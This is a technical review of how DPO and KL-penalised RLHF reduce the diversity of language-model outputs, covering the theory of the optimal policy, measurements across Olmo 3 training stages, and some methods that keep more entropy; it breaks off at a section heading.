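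Their experiments gave a different result. Using Pythia models and the Reddit summaries, they trained one policy with ordinary DPO and another on sampled responses. For the second, they sampled 25 responses per prompt from the SFT model, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with the same loss, settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained on sampled responses won by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the number of human preferences. The ordinary DPO policy also improved after a round of training on its own samples, with no further human labels. They call this online DPO, but all the responses in a round came from one fixed policy, so it is closer to iterative DPO.

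Swamy and colleagues propose that the advantage comes from a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to score a finished summary. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the policy has to learn how good the possible continuations are at every position. The simpler task is easier to learn from limited data, and training against the reward model then restricts the search to policies that do well by a simple standard. Having more samples does not seem to explain the advantage, since adding prompts from the SFT data nearly tripled the training set and barely changed the win rate.

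Several results fit this account. Reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO policies trained from the same checkpoint on the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the policy's size.

The account also predicts that the advantage will disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and sampling added about 1 point at most. They also tested it using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, as the reward. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Sampling gave no improvement in that test.

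Both predictions held, but other explanations remain. Two-word summaries limit how much one method can outperform another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summary, so its labels may have been too inaccurate to help. The theory also concerns limited data, unlike Shi and colleagues' comparison. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to disappear with enough preferences.

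### DPO in recent training pipelines

Developers don't have to choose between DPO and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 uses DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards, and Lambert lists three other model families from 2025 that use DPO in different ways:

| Model | Developer and date | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, July 2025 | On reasoning traces, after SFT |
| LFM2 | Liquid AI, November 2025 | Length-normalised, on semi-online data, before a final stage of reinforcement learning |
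| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA, December 2025 | Combined with a second loss in one offline stage, on data scored by a reward model |

The final stage for LFM2 uses rewards based on what a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. The second loss in Nemotron 3 is Binary Classifier Optimization, which uses responses labelled good or bad.

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert judges that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one. He thinks that training on a fixed dataset slightly lowers the best performance a model can reach, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can do better. In his view, DPO works especially well in recipes like Olmo's, which train on the outputs of many different teacher models, and may add less in cleaner recipes. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, not the result of a controlled comparison. The experiments with fresh samples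 support his view that a fixed dataset limits performance, but in Ivison and colleagues' tests, better preference data raised scores far more than switching from DPO to PPO.

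## Why training on preferences lowers entropy

DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy, and at the values of β that developers use, that policy usually has lower entropy than the reference model. The preference data can lower entropy further, because the objective amplifies small majorities and any preference labelers have for familiar text. DPO can also overshoot this optimum because it trains on a finite set of pairs.

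### The entropy of the optimal policy

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, look at the ratio between two responses, where the rescaling cancels:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 1 higher, which means that people prefer it 73% of the time. Under the optimal policy, the preferred response is 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, 7.4 times at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. The table shows how this affects the entropy in the earlier example, where only B has a reward of 1.

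| Policy | A | B | C | Entropy | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.00008 | 0.9999 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, almost no entropy is left. Reinforcement learning often uses a much smaller β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They argue that a perfect optimiser of this objective would therefore produce the loss of diversity. Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus doesn't help, because the solution contains the same exponential.

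Values of β are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale, since the optimum depends on r/β. In DPO, the preference rates fix the scale. In reinforcement learning, the developer or the reward model sets it, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

A real language model's entropy would fall less than in the table, because most answers can be phrased in a huge number of ways, and phrasings with nearly equal rewards keep roughly their old proportions. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the ratio between two phrasings by only 11%. The objective removes variety mainly where the rewards differ by more than a small fraction of β.

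### When entropy rises

The formula does not guarantee that entropy falls. Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer one has a reward of 1 while the other has a reward of 0. The reference entropy is 0.33. At β = 0.5, the rarer response has a probability of 0.45 and the entropy rises to 0.69, close to the maximum for two responses. At β = 0.1, the rarer response has a probability of 0.9996 and the entropy falls to 0.004.

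The entropy peaks where the two responses are equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this happens when the difference in reward equals β times the difference in reference log-probability, which here means β = 1/log 9, or 0.455. In one of their simulations, the two best groups of responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model favoured the first. The condition predicts a tie at β = 0.132, and the group more likely under the trained policy changed from the first to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

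For any number of responses, a short calculation gives the direction of change:

dH(π*) / d(1/β) = −Cov( r, log π* )

The covariance is taken over responses sampled from π*. As β gets smaller, entropy falls if the more probable responses tend to have higher rewards, and rises if they tend to have lower ones. In the three-response example, B starts out slightly less likely than a typical sample from the reference model, so entropy first rises, to 1.04 at β = 3, then falls. A rise can't last if one response has the highest reward, because that response eventually becomes the most probable. If SFT has already made good responses likely, the covariance is probably positive from the start.

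Diversity sometimes rises in practice too. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured how much the meanings of sampled answers varied at each training stage of Olmo 3 7B. DPO slightly increased this variation on three mathematics and coding tasks for the reasoning model, and on GSM8K for the Instruct model. The researchers suggest that DPO can partly correct an SFT model whose outputs have become too narrow.

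### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising expected reward without a KL penalty turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, the optimum is a proper distribution, and they recommend viewing fine-tuning as an attempt to approximate that distribution.

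Some papers go further and say that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) offer a proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. If the reference model gives every action a positive probability, so does the optimal policy, because it is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β), which is never zero. They conclude that the policy can't collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

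The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. In the last row of the table, all three responses have positive probability, yet only about one sample in 9,400 is anything other than B. A few dozen samples would almost certainly look the same as samples from a deterministic policy. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward actions as the coefficient approaches zero.

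*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the penalty limits how much entropy training can remove. This is true for bounded rewards, but the limit depends on β, which the paper sets to 0.01 for text-to-image generation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise the odds of an accepted image over a rejected one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. A model trained with such a small β may still produce varied images, but the penalty's effect on the optimum is unlikely to be the main reason.

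Some variety survives at any β, because responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference model. The second term in the formula for the ratio is zero for them. If the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.3 and another 0.003, the first remains 100 times as likely as the second. Any entropy lost here comes from removing wrong answers, which is what the developer wants. But training never makes the rare solution more likely relative to the common one, even with a lower β. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about DPO for programming agents: if the starting model already concentrates on one kind of working solution, so does the DPO optimum.

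GX-Chen and colleagues changed the target to see whether diversity would return. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good response z with the highest probability under the reference model and gives every other good response y the reward r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)). The optimal policy then gives all the good responses the same probability. If the reference model gives two good responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and β = 0.1, the rarer one needs a bonus of only 0.22.

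They tested MARA on creative questions with Qwen3 1.7B, using a reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after ordinary reinforcement learning with the RLOO algorithm, and 4.14 after the same training with MARA. With a different KL penalty, MARA reached 4.62. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the last figure suggests a real gain. Variety in meaning, measured with text embeddings, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 under every method. The theory describes the optimum exactly, but correcting the optimum recovered only part of the lost variety in this experiment.

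### Is the direction of the KL divergence to blame?

A common explanation for lost diversity is that RLHF and DPO use the reverse KL divergence, which researchers call mode-seeking. A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one popular kind of answer. The reverse divergence, KL(policy ‖ target), is an average over the policy's samples, while the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ policy), is an average over the target's.

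*TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, gives the standard reasoning. If the policy never produces a response that the target includes, the forward divergence is infinite, but that response adds nothing to the reverse divergence. The reverse divergence can therefore stay finite even when the policy misses a whole peak of the target. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also describes the reverse divergence as mode-seeking, but treats this as an advantage and changes DPO's regularizer to strengthen the effect.

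The reverse divergence still penalizes a policy for leaving out one of the target's answers, though the penalty is finite. If the target splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy always gives one of them, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, compared with zero for a policy that matches the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the mode-seeking intuition comes from fitting a restricted family of distributions, such as a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks. A single bell curve can't cover both peaks well, so the direction of the divergence determines which compromise is best. A flexible model can match the target, so both divergences have the same minimum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise warns that the intuition assumes a policy with one mode, while pretrained language models have many.

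DPO fits the preference rates implied by its policy to the observed rates. It doesn't minimise the divergence from its policy to the optimal policy, so mode-seeking optimisation can't explain why the policy's entropy falls. The reverse KL affects DPO only by helping to determine the optimal policy.

Replacing the penalty with the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), changes the target to

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

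where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, this gives B a probability of 0.93 and an entropy of 0.29, compared with 0.001 under the reverse penalty. The forward penalty seems to preserve far more variety. But the reverse penalty at β = 0.29 gives exactly the same policy. When rewards take only two values, both penalties keep the reference model's ratios among responses with equal rewards, so they share the same set of optimal policies and differ only in which β leads to which policy.

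Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *The Choice of Divergence*, which concerns reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They partly blame the mode-seeking reverse KL for models that do better on a single attempt but worse over many, and propose using other divergences instead. But when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the reverse KL penalty can reach any optimum that the forward KL penalty can. Any benefit from switching to forward KL would therefore have to come from a more suitable effective penalty strength, the course of training, or the limits of the network.

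*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a small β favours collapse when the network can't represent the target. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, with its correct output spread evenly over 100 answers, and the network can represent only two policies. One keeps all 100 answers and is right 95% of the time, with a divergence from the reference model of 0.49. The other always gives the same correct answer, with a divergence of 5.30. At β = 0.1, the varied policy scores 0.90 on the penalised objective and the single-answer policy scores 0.47. At β = 0.001, the single-answer policy scores higher, 0.995 to 0.950, even though the ideal policy for this β uses all 100 answers and is correct nearly every time. As β shrinks, any advantage in accuracy, however small, eventually outweighs the loss of variety.

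So reinforcement learning can be mode-seeking if language models are inflexible in the relevant way. How often they are would have to be measured, because the paper's argument is only qualitative.

### Small majorities become large ones

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a prompt on which 51% of labelers prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A policy that only maximises reward gives the majority's response every time. The KL penalty softens this, but only as far as β allows. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum and others write the optimum for two responses, under both RLHF and DPO, as

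π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β)

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y to the other response. If the reference model finds the two equally likely, the policy gives the majority's response with these probabilities:

| Share of people who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores the minority, "preference collapse". It can happen even with an accurate reward model. In the table, the rewards are assumed to reproduce people's preferences exactly, so the amplification comes entirely from the exponent 1/β.

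At β = 1, the policy matches people's preferences only if the reference model is neutral. If people split 51 to 49 and the reference model already gives the majority's response 90% of the time, the optimal policy gives it 90.4% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove this bias. Stopping training early doesn't fully remove it either, because the target is biased.

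They propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of matching strength, which makes the optimal probabilities proportional to exp(r), so that a 51 to 49 split in preferences produces the same split in responses. Their PPO experiments used a variant restricted to natural-sounding text. The divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The new objective minimises something close to this divergence, so the result is better evidence that the method works as designed than that people would like the responses more.

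Whether a policy should match the split in labelers' preferences depends on whether the split reflects taste or error. If 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, a model that always suggests tea doesn't reflect the preferences of people who like coffee better. If 70% of labelers pick the correct answer to a hard question, the model shouldn't give the wrong one 30% of the time. A preference dataset records both cases in the same way, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish differences in taste from labelers' mistakes. A small β concentrates probability on the majority's choice, which reduces the effect of labelers' mistakes but also suppresses minority tastes.

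### Typicality bias

Labelers may also prefer familiar text just because it is familiar. Zhang and others call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bias as systematic and concludes that mode collapse is partly a problem of the data.

A simple model shows why even a weak bias could matter. Suppose the reward is a response's quality plus α times its log-probability under the reference model, which serves as a rough measure of how typical it is. For responses of equal quality, the optimal policy is then

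π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

Without the bias toward typical responses, equally good responses keep their old proportions. With the bias and α = β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, so reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85 nats. A bias this small is easy to miss in noisy labels, because people with it would choose the most typical of the three responses over the least typical only 52% of the time. If α is 0.5 and β is still 0.1, they would do so 61% of the time, and the entropy falls to 0.21 nats.

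This effect would be strongest where many answers are equally good, as in creative writing, because no difference in quality outweighs it. It also makes the covariance between reward and log-probability positive, so entropy falls from the start. However, the claim is about human annotators, and models now label most preference data. A judge model could easily have a similar bias, but a finding about people doesn't establish that it does.

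### Overshooting the target

The entropy loss described so far comes from the target that DPO would reach with unlimited data. When each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can go past that target.

The overshoot matters most for near ties. For the pair that splits people 51 to 49, with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the true margin is 0.04. The optimal policy gives the two responses 60% and 40%, with an entropy of 0.67. But a single label is the same for a near tie as for a clear win. If the dataset contains one judgement of this pair and training raises its margin to 1, the chosen response becomes e¹⁰ times as likely as the other, and the entropy falls to 0.0005. In practice, opposing labels on similar pairs and short training runs limit the overshoot.

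More labels don't always fix the problem. Yu and colleagues label any attempt at a programming task that passes the tests as preferred to any attempt that fails. The preference rate is then exactly 100%, so the Bradley-Terry reward difference is infinite however much data one collects. Their equivalence result for their DPO-style loss assumes that training recovers the reward perfectly, which is impossible with such labels.

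These labels also don't protect the variety among passing attempts. In theory, two attempts with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. But the dataset never compares two passing attempts with each other, so the loss can approach zero while one becomes far more likely than the other, as long as the probabilities of both keep rising relative to those of the failures.

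The path of training adds to the risk through the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement, neither of which is part of the RLHF objective.

### Which causes PPO shares

PPO has the same target as DPO, so small reward differences have the same exponential effect. GX-Chen and colleagues state in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper that the loss of diversity doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm. PPO also inherits majority preferences and typicality bias, because its reward model learns from the same kind of labels.

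RLHF with a separate reward model is less likely than DPO to overshoot because of single labels, since reward models usually give finite scores. But a reward model that overfits its labels can still exaggerate the difference between two responses, and the policy will then lose more entropy than people's preferences justify.

PPO has a problem of its own, though, because it learns from its own samples. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training on expected reward without a KL penalty. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Under idealised training, the log of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

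p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 goes to wrong answers. With rewards of 1 and 0, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the first gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06. The more common answer pulls ahead although both are equally good, and its lead then increases the difference in push.

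Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable even for equal rewards, but if every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. Between two correct answers, the drift is proportional to the probability of wrong answers, so it slows as the policy becomes more accurate. Sinha and colleagues describe the KL penalty as merely opposing the pressure to collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully.

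An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that this feedback matters in language models. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 3B to answer with either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s should be the same as before training. But across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured, but some settled on 2, and the target can't explain those runs because it still favours 1. With MARA's bonus for the rarer answer, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

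DPO on a fixed dataset has no such feedback, because the responses the policy currently tends to generate don't affect how often a pair appears. Online DPO samples its pairs from the policy, so it could restore some of the feedback.

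## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage

The KL-penalised objective usually favours a narrower policy, but how much narrower depends on β, the data and the starting model. To measure the loss of diversity, researchers sample many responses to the same prompts before and after each training stage and compare how varied the responses are. The results depend heavily on how researchers define variety.

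### Measures of diversity

Researchers measure variety in wording by counting the distinct n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, in a set of responses. Longer responses contain more distinct n-grams by chance, so a common version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the count by the number expected if the same number of tokens were drawn at random. The measure treats paraphrases as different, even pairs like "The shop is closed" and "The store has shut", which share only one word but mean the same thing.

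Embedding distance is meant to measure variety in meaning. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and responses with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and researchers average it over all pairs. The average is 0 when all the vectors point the same way and about 1 when the responses are unrelated. It doesn't account for correctness, so a wrong answer raises it just as a second good answer does.

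The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. The calculation divides the matrix of cosines by the number of responses, then raises e to the power of the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. Suppose a model writes 16 stories with four unrelated plots, and stories that share a plot have identical embeddings. If each plot appears four times, the Vendi score is 4 and the average distance is 0.80. If one plot appears 13 times and the others once each, the Vendi score is 2.0 and the average distance is 0.35. Agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation when they use the same embeddings.

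Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Two models can both be right half the time and have very different pass@16 scores. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem has a pass@16 of almost 100%, while one that always solves the same half of the problems and never the others has a pass@16 of 50%. But pass@k also rises with accuracy, and it doesn't increase when a model finds two different correct solutions to the same problem instead of one.

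Token entropy takes little compute to measure because it requires only the next-token probabilities, but it can move in the opposite direction from pass@k. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three checkpoints with different amounts of SFT on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Between the first and second checkpoints, token entropy fell from 0.281 to 0.184, while the gap between pass@k and pass@1 grew from 13.7 to 15.3 points. Both fell only with excessive SFT, to 0.024 and 11.2 points.

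### Earlier findings

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) examined each stage of RLHF separately. It measured diversity within prompts, by comparing responses to the same prompt, and across prompts, by comparing responses to different ones. A model that opens every answer in the same way has low diversity across prompts. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the 2024 study found that PPO reduced both kinds of diversity in summarisation but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

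Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with 50 human stories, and had models write 50 stories per prompt. They also gave each model the first 20 tokens of a human story, because base models (those with no post-training) otherwise often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. For all five models tested, the instruction-tuned version wrote less diverse stories than the base version.

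Two of the models, OLMo and OLMo 2, could be tested after each training stage. Diversity within prompts fell at each stage. People usually cite the paper for the steep drop at DPO, which appeared in two measures across prompts. One was recall, the share of human stories that lie close to some generated story. The other was MAUVE, which compares the overall distributions of human and generated text and can't separate diversity from quality. The final reinforcement learning stage had little effect.

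### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed measurements come from Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B in April 2026. Their 15 tasks included summarisation, coding, mathematics, story writing and contested questions. They used about 500 prompts for most tasks and 16 samples per prompt.

The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, and its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models. The Instruct line answers directly, and its SFT data come from a wider range of sources. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the Think models, Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

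The table shows changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

In both lines, SFT removes the most diversity, and DPO removes nearly six times as much in Instruct as in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to Think having already lost most of its diversity before DPO, which left DPO little to remove.

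The Instruct figures need care, because the line starts from the Think model after SFT and not from the base model. Average diversity therefore fell to 38% of the base model's level during Think's SFT, rose to 62% during Instruct's SFT, and dropped back to 39% during DPO. The same path appears in several of the tasks where DPO had its largest effects:

| Task | Base | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO |
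|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.223 | 0.075 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.083 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.218 | 0.068 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| Story writing (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.225 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.141 |

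In the first four rows, DPO removed most of the variety that Instruct's SFT had restored. Some of that variety was probably worthless. On CNN/DailyMail, a judge model preferred the Instruct model's summaries to the reference summaries 20.0% of the time after SFT and 95.4% after DPO. On CRUXEval, embedding distance fell by more than two thirds during DPO, yet pass@16 rose from 73.6% to 84.5%. But on geometry problems from MATH, where DPO also nearly halved the distance, pass@16 fell from 61.0% to 54.9%.

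Karouzos and colleagues studied story writing, as did Peeperkorn and colleagues before them, but their results seem to disagree. The earlier paper found a steep drop in diversity from DPO. In the Instruct line of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed 49% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 9%. The papers used different models and training data. They also measured different things, and the results could both be true of the same model, because the steep DPO drop came from measures across prompts, while Karouzos and colleagues compared stories written for the same prompt.

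The largest of the few increases in diversity during DPO mentioned earlier, on GSM8K in the Instruct line, equalled 21% of the base model's diversity and remained when only correct answers were counted. Reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added. In the Think line, the three increases were at most 5% of the base level. However, when diversity was measured by code structure, it increased during DPO among programs that passed their tests, in both lines and on both coding tasks.

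The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity, because these models also learned less, and a training method that barely changes a model's behaviour will preserve its diversity. The RL-Zero models' accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 49.8% to 61.0%, around the base model's 56.0% and far below Think's 93%.

Karouzos and colleagues also suppressed the Think models' reasoning to test whether it caused the low diversity. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task, but their detailed results for summarisation contradict this. On Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the win rate against reference summaries fell from 38.2% to 12.5%, so the added diversity may have come largely from bad summaries. On most other tasks, diversity changed little or fell.

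This design can't separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its data. Think and Instruct differ in their SFT data, their DPO pairs and their starting points, and there is only one run of each recipe, at one model size. No run applied DPO directly to the base model or gave both lines the same DPO pairs after different SFT. The results still show that the diversity loss from DPO can be small or large within one model family, so a single figure for it would be misleading.

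### Why wording stays varied while meaning converges

Distinct n-grams and embeddings give nearly opposite results when used to measure diversity. On WritingPrompts, Think's EAD score, which measures distinct n-grams, rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final one, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied vocabulary to express the same content.

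The optimal policy roughly preserves the proportions of phrasings with nearly equal rewards, so wording might well stay as varied as before, but that doesn't explain why the EAD score more than tripled. Part of the increase may come from less repetition within each story. EAD pools the n-grams from all 16 responses, so a phrase repeated within one story lowers the score as much as a phrase shared by two stories. Base models tend to repeat themselves, and post-training largely fixes this, so the score can rise even if the stories have become more alike.

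Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 effective responses out of 16. In story writing it fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lines. On GSM8K, the base model started at only 2.1, since there are few ways to solve a school mathematics problem, and Think ended at 1.3.

### Removing wrong answers or narrowing the good ones

Removing a model's mistakes reduces the diversity of its responses, because mistakes vary. To distinguish this effect from a narrower range of correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured embedding distance among all responses and among only the correct ones. If the distance among correct responses falls as much as the overall distance, the model's range of correct answers has narrowed, but if it barely falls, training has mostly removed errors.

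On HumanEval, the overall distance fell from 0.411 for the base model to 0.093 for the final Instruct model. Among correct programs it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. About a tenth of the loss was therefore narrowing, and the rest was the removal of broken programs. Karouzos and colleagues give these shares for the tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
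| HumanEval (coding) | under 10% |
| MBPP (coding) | 38% |
| Three mathematics tasks | 57–64% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83% |

The MBPP figure is doubtful. The average distances in the paper's appendix imply that 62–65% of the diversity loss was narrowing, which would be about the same share as for mathematics.

The method may also understate narrowing on hard tasks. It counts a problem for a model only if that model produced at least two correct responses, and the base model was right just 18% of the time on HumanEval. The base model's distance among correct programs therefore comes from the problems it solved most often, which probably allow fewer different solutions, while the final models' figures also cover harder problems.

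This split can't be calculated for stories and contested questions, where loss of diversity matters most, because they have no correct answer to filter by.

### Who gains and who loses

Someone who reads only one answer per question is mostly better off with Think than with the base model. On GSM8K, a single answer is right 56% of the time from the base model and 93% of the time from Think. Given 16 attempts, the base model gets at least one right answer on 94.8% of problems (pass@16), so it can solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

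Repeated sampling helps less when a model's answers are less diverse. One common method, majority voting, takes the most frequent of many answers. With 16 answers, it raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both scored about 49% with one answer. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 points for the Think model.

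Repeated sampling helps least when the model's most likely answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, pass@16 fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning. As a model concentrates on one answer to the questions it has solved, it also gives fewer different answers to unsolved questions, so it is less likely to solve them by chance.

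Less diversity could leave agents that act over many steps without a fallback. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that always buys a laptop charger through the brand's page. Until that page is blocked, the agent works as well as one that knows several routes. The example illustrates the risk but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

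GPT-4.1 mini preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. Because it compared two stories at a time, it couldn't penalize a model for writing the same story repeatedly. Someone who asks for one story probably gets a better one, but ten requests, whether from one person or several, produce fewer distinct ideas. The base model is also easy to beat. After SFT alone, Think already won 96.8% of comparisons and Instruct 93.1%, and DPO added 1.2 and 3.8 points respectively.

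On contested questions, a narrower model may present one side of a disagreement as the answer. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, both lines lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance. This loss can't show whether any views disappeared, or which ones, because two responses can take opposite positions in very similar language.

Comparing models with people gives a better idea of how much variety is missing. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two sampled answers to the same survey question match, and divided this by how often two people's answers match. For three of four instruction-tuned models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, so two answers from the same model typically matched much more often than answers from two people. On programming problems, the corresponding ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied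 than those of human programmers.

A model with a narrow default could still serve people who disagree with that default if it adopted another view on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training preserves this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as putting the individual or the group first. They trained models to favour one side, then told them to answer from the other. As training went on, the models increasingly chose the trained side anyway. This happened with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and weakening the KL penalty made it worse in RLHF and DPO.

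In most failures, the models could no longer identify which option matched the requested view; they rarely refused the instruction. A user may therefore be unable to recover a missing view just by asking for it. However, every label in the DPO runs favoured the same side, which is far more one-sided than ordinary preference data, so the experiment shows what strong pressure can do rather than what typical training does.

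## Methods that keep more entropy, and what they cost

DPO can keep more entropy without a new loss. A higher β moves the optimal policy closer to the reference model, and stopping training earlier leaves the policy closer to where it started, but both give up some of what preference training would have taught the model. Raising the sampling temperature is easier still because it needs no retraining. A new method is worth using only if it gives more variety than these three at the same quality.

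### Separate weights for the two parts of the KL penalty

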